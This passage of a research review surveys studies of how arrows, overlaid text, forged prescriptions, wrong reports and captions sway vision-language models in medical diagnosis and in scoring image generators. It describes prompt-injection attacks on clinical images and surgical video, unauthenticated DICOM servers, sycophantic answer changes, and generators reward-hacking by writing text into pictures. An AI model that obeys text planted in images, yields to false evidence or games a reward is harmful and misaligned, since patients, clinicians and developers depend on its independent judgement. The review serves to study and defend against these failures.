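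The ink showed that a doctor was suspicious, and the drain showed that a doctor had already made the diagnosis. These figures don't apply to VLMs, which learn from much more varied images and receive a question with each one, but VLMs could make the same kind of mistake.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 scans, of which 50 show a lesion with an arrow beside it and 50 are healthy and unmarked. Two models each score 90%. Model A closely examines the area each arrow points to, finds 45 of the lesions and clears 45 of the healthy scans. Model B reports a lesion whenever there is an arrow, so it gets all 50 marked scans right, and it clears 40 of the healthy ones.

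Now a trainee puts arrows on 20 healthy scans, each pointing to a harmless shadow. If A is as accurate as before, it correctly calls about 18 of them healthy, while B calls none of them healthy. The trainee may then take B's answers as confirmation, since clinicians defer to suggestions too. The benchmark couldn't show this difference because all its arrows pointed to real lesions.

The location of an arrow can also give away part of the answer. If the options name diseases of different organs, an arrow at the gallbladder lets a model rule out the liver disease, even if it can't tell what is wrong with the gallbladder. The question then no longer tests whether the model can find the abnormality unaided. Other questions, such as "What is the structure at the arrow?", can't be asked without an arrow.

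### Removing the arrows from exam questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such giveaways in 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical collections, including the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They define a shortcut as a signal that lets a model beat chance without the skill the question is meant to test. They judged each question separately because the same mark can be a shortcut in one question and necessary in another.

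Their automatic screening found drawn marks or overlays on 4,970 of 13,940 images (36%) and leftover text on 5,645. To measure how much models depend on the marks, the researchers removed marks and asked the questions again.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 selected 856 cases in which an added mark pointed to the relevant finding and the question still made sense without the mark. The selection excluded calipers. A caliper also shows that somebody found a structure worth measuring, but this experiment can't show whether calipers influence a model. Image-editing software produced 200 acceptable pairs of images from a sample of 370 cases. The two images in each pair were identical except for the mark. Medical reviewers checked 46 of the edited images and found 45 valid, with a minor concern about the other.

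The researchers ran 16 model configurations ten times on each version, and the table shows eight of those configurations. The last column gives the share of answers that were right with the mark and wrong without it, counting only answers whose explanation used the mark.

| Model | Accuracy change after removing the mark (points) | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 | 6.5 |
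| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 | 14.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −1.50 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −3.75 | 13.4 |

The marks helped only slightly. The largest drop in the table amounts to 7 or 8 questions out of 200, and the average over all 16 configurations was about 1 point. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the smallest Qwen3.5 model and a much larger one lost about the same amount.

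The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their answers depended on the mark. Qwen3.5 models used the mark in 40.7% of their explanations, but 13.8% of those answers were lost when the mark was removed. For Qwen3-VL models, the figures were 36.6% and 4.6%. These loss rates probably overstate dependence, because answers also vary from run to run. The two configurations of MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, lost 4.9% of such answers even though their average accuracy rose slightly without the marks.

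The effect may be small partly because the models relied little on the images. Across 13 configurations of open models, accuracy on all 7,706 questions was 62.63% with everything supplied and 53.96% without the image. The wording of the answer options mattered more than the arrows. When Wang and colleagues lengthened wrong options so that the right one was no longer the longest, accuracy fell by an average of 6.58 percentage points, although the rewording may have made some questions harder in other ways.

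The experiment also used only marks that pointed to a relevant finding, so removing them measured how much correct marks had helped. It did not test how often a model would follow an arrow to the wrong place, and a model that performs just as well without correct arrows could still be misled by incorrect ones.

Few images gave away the answer directly. Of 4,122 cases with text in the image, 65 had text that revealed or strongly suggested the answer. Of 1,347 cases with a possible clue from a device or other treatment material, the researchers confirmed 9 as shortcuts and called 48 borderline. Exam questions therefore seem to contain few clues like the chest drain, but hospital archives could contain many more, because nobody selected those images to make fair questions. Wang and colleagues recommend leaving out the confirmed device cases, since erasing a tube or an implant would change the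 medical content of the image.

### What a benchmark with fewer shortcuts measures

The researchers then built a smaller benchmark, also called MedQA-MM. They started with 4,432 questions from three of the six collections, scored them for difficulty and dependence on the image, repaired or removed those with shortcuts, and kept 1,000. The table compares accuracy in percent on this set with the earlier results for open models.

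| What the model receives | All 7,706 questions | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 | 26.59 |
| Question and options | 53.96 | 5.21 |
| Image and options | 43.84 | 28.47 |
| Options only | 29.71 | 12.33 |

The fall from 63% to 27% doesn't measure how much shortcuts had inflated the scores, because the two columns cover different questions and the researchers chose the 1,000 partly because they were hard. Models without the image scored 5.21%, far below the 20% or more that random guessing would get on the source collections. Removing clues alone would be very unlikely to push scores that far below chance, but a selection that favoured questions on which the text leads models to a wrong answer would explain it.

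Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions or data. Medical experts classified 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to such flaws and only 2 to shortcuts or anchoring. The set is still useful for its intended purpose, because a model can't do well on it from the text alone. The 200 matched pairs are much better evidence of the effect of marks than the drop in the benchmark score.

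### Adding circles to faces

Researchers can also add marks to images to test whether a model can use them. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added red circles to 4,746 photographs of patients with genetic diseases that often affect the face. An image-editing model chose the areas to circle, and the researchers copied its circles onto sharpened versions of the photographs. Three open VLMs then each listed 50 possible diseases, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if the list included the right disease.

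For the 882 photographs of more common diseases in the collection, accuracy was 0.45 to 1.02 percentage points higher with circles than with the original photographs, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The best of the three models, Gemma-4-31B, went from 15.87% to 16.89%. For the rarer diseases, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 0.57% to 1.27%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a single random list of 50 diseases, used for every patient, scored 8.15%. The list had an advantage because it was drawn from the 581 diseases in the study, while the models could name any disease, but the improved accuracy is still so far below the list's that the improvement has no practical value.

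The circles helped more when they were in the right place. Two physicians rated each circled image, and for the more common diseases Gemma-4-31B gained 5.76 points on the images that one physician rated "good" and 4.46 points on those that the other rated "good". These gains compare the same sharpened photographs with and without circles, so easier faces alone can't explain them. But the physicians knew the diagnosis when they rated the circles, so a clinic still looking for the diagnosis couldn't pick out the well-circled images in the same way.

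A well-placed circle might help the model see an unusual feature, or it might only indicate that an area, such as the eyes, is abnormal and so shorten the list of likely diseases. The study can't separate these explanations. Circling normal eyes would help to tell them apart, because a model that responded only to the circle would still list diseases of the eyes.

Another control suggests that the circles brought only small overall gains because the models made little use of the face. Song and colleagues replaced each patient's circled photograph with another patient's but kept the original diagnosis as the right answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.68 to 1.25 points for the more common diseases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The models named many of the same diseases whoever was in the picture.

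Gemma-4-31B did better when it first described the circled face and then diagnosed from that description alone. Its accuracy on the more common diseases reached 18.25%, significantly higher than with the original photographs. Part of the difficulty may therefore be in linking visible features to medical knowledge, which a circle doesn't address.

### An arrow on sixteen urology images

In *An Exploratory Study*, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026) tested the arrow, probably the mark that clinicians know best. In May 2025, they showed four chatbots 16 urology images, first unmarked and then with a red arrow beside the main finding. One investigator scored each answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (complete, with the critical finding identified). Gemini refused every image and Copilot refused four.

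| Chatbot | Images scored | Better with arrow | Worse with arrow | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 16 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Copilot | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

None of the changes was statistically detectable, but there were too few images to rule out a useful benefit. In the published scores, the three chatbots improved in 9 of 12 comparisons on the four CT scans and got worse in 1. On the other images, they improved in 8 and got worse in 12. An arrow may help more on a CT slice because the slice shows many structures at once, but four scans are too few to establish that.

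The request also changed when the arrow was added. Each chatbot was first asked to describe the findings in the image, then to identify the finding at the red arrow. The scoring scale rewards a complete description, so a chatbot that described only the finding at the arrow, as asked, could have lost points. The marked image always came second, each chatbot answered only once, and the investigator knew which answers had come with an arrow.

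Of the 16 images, an ultrasound of a normal bladder comes closest to testing a misleading arrow, because the arrow suggested a finding where nothing was wrong. ChatGPT scored 5 both times, while Grok's score fell from 4 to 3 and Copilot refused to interpret the image. A larger study with many normal images could show how often an arrow alone leads a model to report a lesion.

### Boxes, contours and a user's wrong suggestion

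The finding that seems to connect marks most closely with sycophancy comes from *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 24 models 2,122 diagnostic questions, each with an image and a sentence from a supposed patient, medical student or physician that recommended a wrong answer. One such sentence was a claim that a friend with an identical scan had received that diagnosis. The sycophancy rate, the share of answers that matched the wrong suggestion, was 45.98% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59.15% for GPT-4.1 and 98.75% for LLaVA-Med V1.5, a medical model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

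Each question concerned an area in a box, an area inside a traced contour, an area covered by a coloured mask, or the whole image. Sycophancy was highest for boxes, then whole images, and generally lower for contours and masks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that boxes and whole images give the model less detail about the lesion, so it relies more on what the user says. This fits Barua and colleagues' finding that text has more influence when the visual evidence is weak.

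But the wrong answer came from the user's sentence, and the box only showed which area the question was about. So models agreed with misleading text most often on questions that happened to use a box. If marks in general had this effect, contours and masks should also have produced higher rates of sycophancy than whole images, and they did not.

The result also doesn't show that the boxes caused the difference, because the researchers didn't test the same images without the boxes. The four kinds of question used different images, which may have differed in difficulty, and models were more sycophantic in the medical departments where they were less accurate. Sycophancy also varied greatly by type of image. GPT-4.1's rate was 87.98% on endoscopy images and 39.00% on ordinary MRI scans. The paper's example of a boxed image is an endoscopy image, and if many of the other boxed images are too,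 the type of image could explain much of the result.

The rates overstate how often suggestions changed the model's answer, because they include questions on which it would have chosen the suggested answer anyway. LLaVA-Med V1.5 matched the suggestion 98.75% of the time but changed its answer on 70.71% of questions. The researchers also kept only suggestions that had worked in early trials, so ordinary remarks from patients and doctors would probably have less effect.

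## Misleading text placed in clinical images

Clinicians put arrows and calipers on scans for medical purposes, but someone could also add text to change the diagnosis. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested such text in 594 attacks on four models. They used CT, MRI, ultrasound and endoscopy images, skin photographs and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Each model described the images with and without added text meant to make it report a healthy organ, and a physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion.

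| Model | Lesions missed, no added text (%) | Lesions missed, with added text (%) | Detections lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 | 86 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 | 86 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. GPT-4o found 78% of the lesions without the added text and 11% with it, so it lost 67 of every 78 detections. The paper measures the added text's success by subtracting the second rate from the first, which gives 67 points for GPT-4o and 51 for Reka Core. Reka Core's difference is smaller only because it detected fewer lesions without the added text, so it doesn't show that Reka Core is more resistant.

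Newer models have since replaced all four. The rates also combine results for text in the typed request and text in an image, so they don't measure the effect of text in images alone. The physician counted an answer as harmless if it included a statement that the model had left out the disease because of an instruction, so the table includes only misses without that warning.

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: reminding the model of its ethical duties, having a second copy of the model check the first answer and look for malicious content, and doing both. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy may have helped so little because it had to inspect the same manipulated input. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 35 of 54 attempts (64.8%) to 15 of 54 (27.8%).

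Later models were not clearly safer. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, also used 18 cancer cases from the same six kinds of image. Text attacks succeeded 38% of the time on MedGemma, 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant, but one medical model and 18 cases are weak evidence for this. Resistance to text didn't predict resistance to other tampering. Attacks that altered pixels without adding words succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5 and 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus.

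### False results in surgical video

Surgeons may one day have a VLM watch an operation and warn them of bleeding or a needle left inside the patient. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips. The models had to find sponges, needles, specimen bags, bleeding and polyps, name the phase of the operation, rate the surgeon's skill, and judge whether the anatomy was clear enough to cut safely during gallbladder removal.

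The added text was a false statement about the clip that looked like a result from another system, which makes it closer to an endorsement than to an instruction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No added text | False statement in the request | False result on screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 70 | 21 | 16 |
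| o4-mini | 65 | 21 | 24 |

Random guessing would get about 40% right on this mix of tasks. Three of the models scored far below that, so they must often have given the text's false result as their answer rather than guessing. Text that appeared only briefly did less harm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro held up much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its answers sometimes included a warning that the text on screen didn't match the video. But newer models were not always more resistant. o4-mini ended up about as accurate as the tested version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, despite being over a year newer. All four models are now out of date.

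The right answer to the main test's yes/no tasks was always "yes", so a model that reported bleeding in every clip would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues corrected this for bleeding by adding ten clips without any. The text could evidently cause false alarms as well as missed bleeding. A false on-screen report of bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy on the added clips from 70% to 3%, and a false report of no bleeding cut its accuracy on bleeding clips from 100% to 42%.

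The only defence tested was making the model assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering. In the attacks on the bleeding clips, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini's from 50% to 37%. Each model gave only about 30 answers, so o4-mini's drop represents four answers.

The intermediate assessments were often wrong too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts what the model perceives as well as overriding its verdict, though the model may instead have described the scene to fit an answer it was already likely to give. They propose an alarm that goes off when the intermediate assessments contradict the verdict. It would miss cases where both are wrong, but it might catch some attacks, because the models usually got the colour right even under attack. The study didn't test the alarm or their other proposals, such as checking frames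 for unexpected text before the model receives them.

### Rejecting a forged prescription and giving way

A person can also mislead a model by showing it a false document instead of altering the scan. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, using 19,200 conversations with four small open models. Each conversation began with a yes/no question about a real CT, MRI or X-ray image. If the model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a fabricated prescription that supported the wrong answer.

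The models switched away from 80.1% of their 6,488 correct answers in the main version of the experiment. The share was 79.4% without the forged prescription and 80.7% with it. On average, the forgery seems to make almost no difference, but it had opposite effects on two of the models.

| Model | Gave way, words only (%) | Gave way, with prescription (%) | Rejected the prescription while still right | Gave way later |
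|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.6 | 93.1 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3 | 87.6 | 385 | 296 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4 | 45.8 | 513 | 56 |
| MedGemma-4B | 99.3 | 99.9 | 9 | 9 |

The prescription made Qwen2.5-VL-7B give in more often and Qwen3-VL-8B less often. Ahmed and colleagues think it made Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the image. When that model's first answer was wrong and the user agreed with it, the model corrected itself on 70% of questions with the prescription and 47% without it.

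The paper's central claim is that a model can reject a forged prescription as evidence and still adopt its answer. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence while giving the right answer, but in 362 of these (40%) it later switched to the prescription's answer. Sometimes both happened in the same reply. For example, when shown a scan with two visible kidneys, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed, yet switched to the wrong answer.

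The 40% combines very different rates from the two models that account for nearly all these cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave way after 77% of its rejections and Qwen3-VL-8B after 11%. Rejecting the prescription at once made little difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Among the conversations in which it kept the right answer through the first challenge, it kept it to the end in 21% if it had rejected the prescription at once and in 17% if it hadn't.

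However, "seeing through the forgery" overstates what most of these rejections show, because a reply counted if it dismissed the prescription for any reason, such as being unrelated to the image. Of the 2,609 replies in which a model accepted the document's answer, only 6 called the document fake. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers told the models beforehand that all documents were synthetic, and the number of such replies rose to 174, with 172 from Qwen3-VL-8B. The clearest cases of a model calling a document fake and still giving the document's answer therefore come from conversations in which the model had been told it was synthetic.

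The later changes of answer also don't show that the document caused them, because the user kept pressing for the same answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched to that answer in 71% of conversations without a document. The experiment does show that a model's statement rejecting false evidence doesn't guarantee that its answer will stay independent of that evidence.

Telling the models that the documents were synthetic was not a reliable defence either. This notice reduced how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave in from 77.8% to 47.3% when the user claimed specialists' backing but showed no document. However, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 89.4% to 99.6% when the user merely insisted and showed the prescription. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and had to answer yes or no, without the option to decline. The prescription was also crude, and a realistic one might be harder to reject.

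### A wrong report without an attacker

A report filed under the wrong patient can have the same effect on a model as a forged report. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. They used 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal, and swapped either the report or the image for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table shows accuracy in percent for the two strongest models. In the last row, an answer is counted as correct if it matches the report.

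| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and its own report | 83 | 83 |
| Report only | 83 | 83 |
| X-ray only | 67 | 68 |
| X-ray with an opposite report | 18 | 17 |
| Report with an opposite X-ray | 82 | 82 |

A model that ignored the X-ray and read reports with 83% accuracy would score 17% when every report came from the opposite group. Both models scored within a percentage point of that. They could get some information from the X-ray, as the third row shows, but seem to have barely used it when a report was present.

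The test favours models that rely on the report. Software had derived the dataset's labels from radiologists' reports, so the text was bound to predict them well. A report on the current X-ray is also normally good evidence, so relying on it is mainly a fault when the model is meant to give an independent second reading.

Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. They were better at ignoring clearly irrelevant text. When Restrepo and colleagues added five older reports, mostly about other parts of the body, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, a much weaker model, fell from 79% to 66%.

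*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar dependence in newer models. A radiologist confirmed the finding on each X-ray. The 240 cases came with either reliable or misleading context, and the model had to choose among 12 findings. GPT-5.5 was right in 30.4% of cases from the X-ray alone, 70.8% with a correct draft note and 10.8% with a misleading one, a difference of 60 points between the two kinds of note.

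They also counted how often misleading context made a model abandon an answer it had got right from the image alone. Averaged over ten models, this happened in 45.6% to 78.1% of cases, depending on the kind of text, and in 35.7% to 61.7% for visual context such as another patient's earlier X-ray or a misplaced arrow. Some of these changes must be noise, because two of the models were barely better than chance to begin with. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence that the text influenced the models. Of the answers that changed after misleading text, 74.6% moved to the finding the text suggested, whereas picking a wrong finding at random would match it about 9% of the time. For visual context, 17.6% of changed answers moved to the suggested finding.

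In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found that false labels written in pen on pathology slides cut the accuracy of three older models to 0%.

### Who could alter the image

None of these attacks requires access to the model itself, because the attacker only has to change something the model receives. A user can upload a false document without any access to hospital systems. Someone at an outside imaging centre could alter scans before sending them to the hospital on disc or through a server. A hospital employee with access to the image archive could also alter images. If the hospital sends images to an outside company's model, Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension could alter the request on its way. For live surgery, Zhang and colleagues consider the connection between the camera equipment and the model the most likely weak point.

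Strangers can also connect to some medical image servers. Hospitals store and send scans using DICOM, a standard that leaves authentication optional. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) found 3,979 DICOM services on the internet that used no encryption and accepted connections without authentication. Around half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. For ethical reasons, the researchers sent only a basic test message and didn't try to read or store anything, so it is unknown how many would accept an altered scan. They say services this open typically allow every operation, including storing files.

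An attacker with that much access could do damage without a VLM. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Mirsky and colleagues added and removed signs of lung cancer in scans. VLMs probably reduce the skill required, since a line of text is easier to produce than a convincing tumour.

A clinician might not notice the text because it is too faint or small, or because it resembles the readouts that equipment normally puts on a screen. Zhang and colleagues tested two such versions, which were generally less effective than obvious text. However, one of them lowered o4-mini's accuracy on bleeding clips from 80% to 50%, as much as the obvious text did. The surgeon's screen may never show the text if it is added after the video leaves the operating room. Neither this study nor the one on cancer images describes a test of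 whether clinicians notice the text, so how often they would miss it is still a matter of judgement.

The frequency of such attacks is also unknown, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of real cases. Misfiled reports and mistaken draft notes may well be the more common danger, since they need no motive or technical skill. These mistakes require different safeguards from deliberate attacks. Encryption and digital signatures, which Mirsky and colleagues considered the best defence against altered scans, can show that a file has changed since someone signed it, but not that a colleague attached the wrong report by mistake before signing.

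## Image scores raised by boxes and captions

Developers of image generators, which make pictures from written instructions, often have a VLM score how well each picture matches its instruction. Text on the picture can change that score, just as text on a scan can change a diagnosis. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether boxes, captions and other alterations raise the score without improving the match.

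Developers use these scores to rank and train generators. In training, the generator makes several pictures for one instruction, the VLM scores them, and software adjusts the generator to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score doesn't include a reason, so if captions raise it, training can make captions more common. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, reward hacking, as improving on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal while getting worse at the goal itself.

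Even a small rise can matter. If two generators average 1.60 and 1.65, a caption worth 0.1 points reverses their order.

### Pictures that only partly match

The test set, called FRAME, has 500 pictures, with 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. For each picture, the researchers picked elements at random, such as three flamingos, a meadow and drinking from a watering hole, and had GPT-4o write them up as an instruction. They then changed some of the elements, for example to four flamingos in a rainforest, and had OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 draw the changed version. People scored how well each picture matched the original instruction, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.57, so most pictures had plenty of room for a higher score.

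Eight VLMs, the judges, scored the same pictures from 0 to 5, both as they were and after these alterations:

- boxes drawn by hand around the main objects
- the words "Reference Image"
- one keyword from the instruction, such as "Cat"
- the whole instruction, printed on the picture as a caption
- a change in brightness, or in gamma, which mainly affects the mid-tones
- a black border

The table gives the percentage change in each judge's average score, calculated from the published averages. It leaves out outdoor scenes, which had no objects to box or name.

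| Judge | Score before | Boxes | Whole instruction | Keyword | "Reference Image" | Brightness | Gamma | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6 | +11 | +7 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | +6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.4 | −1 | +6 | +7 | +2 | +6 | +6 | +10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | +51 | +22 | +5 | −4 | +3 | +9 | +4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2 | +21 | +12 | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.4 | −1 | +8 | +5 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
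| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.0 | +11 | +78 | +19 | +21 | +10 | +6 | +16 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.0 | +4 | +26 | +7 | +2 | +4 | +2 | +5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.7 | −3 | +23 | +4 | +3 | +5 | +2 | 0 |

The whole instruction had the most consistent effect, raising every judge's average score in every domain, including outdoor scenes. Boxes greatly raised the average scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but slightly lowered those from three other judges.

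The percentages exaggerate the effect on judges that initially gave low scores. On indoor scenes, the caption raised LLaVA-1.5's average by 107.5%, from 1.11 to 2.30. On animals, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's average by only 43.9%, from 3.17 to 4.56, but this was a larger increase in points (1.39 versus 1.19).

### Which rises are convincing

The small rises are weaker evidence than they look, because Hwang and colleagues tried many settings for each judge and domain (16 levels of brightness, 16 of gamma, seven border widths and five positions for each text) and reported only the most effective. The highest of 16 slightly noisy averages will usually beat the original score even if brightness has no effect. Someone trying to cheat would search the same way, but would also need the chosen setting to work on new pictures, which the study didn't test.

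The paper appears to test only one version of the boxes and one version of a beauty filter, applied to the pictures of people. Boxes raised 21 of 32 average scores, and the filter raised 4 of 8. The paper's claim that judges consistently inflate their scores therefore holds for the caption but not for every alteration.

Boxes could also make a score more accurate. For example, boxes around four flamingos could help a judge count them. With boxes, GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05, closer to the human average of 2.48. This doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because the human scale started at 1 and people scored only the match, while the judges' prompt also mentioned quality and coherence. The researchers had a human score for every picture, so they could have checked whether the judges agreed with people more or less when boxes were added, but they don't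 report this comparison.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The caption raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini by about the same percentage, and boxes affected only GPT-4.1. Hwang and colleagues also note that alterations raised GPT-4o's average in 67.65% of combinations of domain and alteration, compared with 64.71% for GPT-4o-mini. The difference is one combination (23 against 22), which is no reason to prefer the smaller model.

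### Other prompts, pairs of pictures and combined cues

The follow-up tests used only GPT-4.1-mini. Telling it to disregard superficial changes reduced the caption's effect from 5.8% to 5.3%, and asking it to reason step by step increased the effect to 6.0%. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the border's effect from 10.4% to 7.4%, but it also made boxes raise scores by 4.1% instead of lowering them by 1.0%. The researchers suggest that boxes direct the model's attention to the objects while it reasons. The caption had little effect on GPT-4.1-mini even without these prompts, so the test can't show whether either prompt would help a judge like LLaVA-OneVision.

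Captions also affected the results when the model compared two pictures instead of scoring one. The researchers generated a second picture for each instruction and asked GPT-4.1-mini which of the two was better, in both orders. In four of the five domains, the original pictures won more often than the second set only when the caption was added to them. This matters for leaderboards that rank image generators by such comparisons, though the paper shows the win rates only as a plot.

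Combining two alterations added little. For indoor scenes, the best pair raised the average by 22.9%, compared with 17.1% for the best single alteration. In the other domains the extra gain was at most 2 percentage points, even though the researchers again reported only the best pair. The best pair included the caption in four of the five domains.

### Evidence, or an echo of the question

A judge may take the caption "three flamingos" as evidence that the picture contains three, which would be a mistake about what the picture shows. It may instead give a higher score because the words in the picture match the words in the question, which could happen even if it had counted the flamingos correctly.

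FRAME can't separate these explanations. The whole instruction had more effect than a keyword on seven of the eight judges, but it both contains more facts and repeats more words. The "Reference Image" label is a control because it does neither. It changed the scores of seven judges by 4% or less, so for most judges, the presence of text alone doesn't raise the score much.

A better test would put different captions on the same picture. For example, the instruction might ask for three flamingos drinking in a meadow, while the picture shows four in a rainforest.

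| Caption on the picture | Score if the judge treats it as evidence | Score if the judge rewards repetition |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Rises | Rises |
| The same facts in other words ("a trio of long-legged pink birds sipping from a pool on open grass") | Rises | Hardly changes |
| A true description ("four flamingos drinking in a rainforest") | Stays the same or falls | Rises |

The researcher should also ask the judge how many flamingos there are. If the answer changes from four to three when the caption appears, the judge is using the caption as evidence. If the judge still counts four but gives a higher score, repetition is the more likely cause.

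Both explanations could also be incomplete, because text can change a score without describing the picture. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, printed ratings from 0 to 10 on 700 street photographs and asked six small VLMs to rate the photographs' visual appeal. High printed numbers raised the models' ratings and low ones reduced them. When the printed text was an instruction to rate the image 2, 4, 6 or 8 out of 10, Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly that number every time. Gemma-4-E4B's ratings shifted the least, by an average of 0.63 points.

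The wording mattered in the three models on which Shalankin varied it. "Score: X/10" generally had the most effect, and a statement that another person had given the rating generally had the least. This is evidence against deference as the main cause, as it was for the decision models that Li and colleagues tested. The models may have been copying text that looked like the answer they had to produce, since the prompt asked for an answer in a field named "score". But copying can't fully explain FRAME, because a caption that repeats the instruction doesn't supply a number to copy.

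### Newer judges

Qwen3-VL-8B is newer than any of the judges in FRAME, so newer models are not automatically more resistant. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, come closer to testing the larger ones. Their judges scored written answers to questions about an image from 1 to 10, then scored them again after the question or its keywords had appeared as text on the image. If y is the first score and ŷ the second, then

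stability = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A value of 1 means the text made no difference. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.933, GPT-5.1 0.908, GPT-4.1 mini (also a judge in FRAME) 0.904 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.903. For an answer that first scored 8, this is a shift of about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.7 for the others. Small open models improved more, from 0.767 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.880 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

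This suggests modest progress at best, but the test differs from FRAME in important ways. The judges scored an answer about the picture rather than the picture itself, and the measure doesn't distinguish higher scores from lower ones. Many judges also gave different scores when they repeated the same task, so some of the shift is noise. Noise can't explain all of it, because LLaVA-Critic-7B hardly varied between runs and still averaged only 0.864.

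### What generators have learned from the scores

Image generators have learned to raise their scores by writing text in the picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a generator trained to draw a requested number of animals, using a reward that depended on the VLM LLaVA. The generator learned to write something resembling the number instead. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". According to Hong and colleagues, the reward compared LLaVA's description of the picture with the instruction, so the text only had to appear in that description to raise the reward.

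In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar fault. They trained the generator FLUX.2-dev with a reward based on about 5 million human votes, plus a checklist of yes/no questions that a VLM answered about each picture. Unrequested or garbled text was one of two recurring problems in the 205 failures they examined. In one picture, the generator put meaningless strings on a napkin although the instruction asked for no text.

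They attribute the garbled strings to the reward based on human votes, not to the checklist. Because the strings don't repeat the instruction, this case doesn't confirm that generators learn to add the kind of caption that worked in FRAME. It does show that training on a learned score can produce text that nobody asked for.

Ban and colleagues responded with a veto. If z is a picture's vote-based reward, measured against the average picture, and v is 1 when a detector finds unwanted text and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

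z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

If a picture contains unwanted text, the veto cuts a reward of 1.2 to 0 but leaves a reward of −0.5 unchanged, and it never adds a reward for avoiding text. When the researchers instead rewarded the generator for passing the detectors, which also checked for unwanted photorealism, its pictures beat the original model's 52.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% under the veto. They argue that an extra reward gives the generator something new to exploit.

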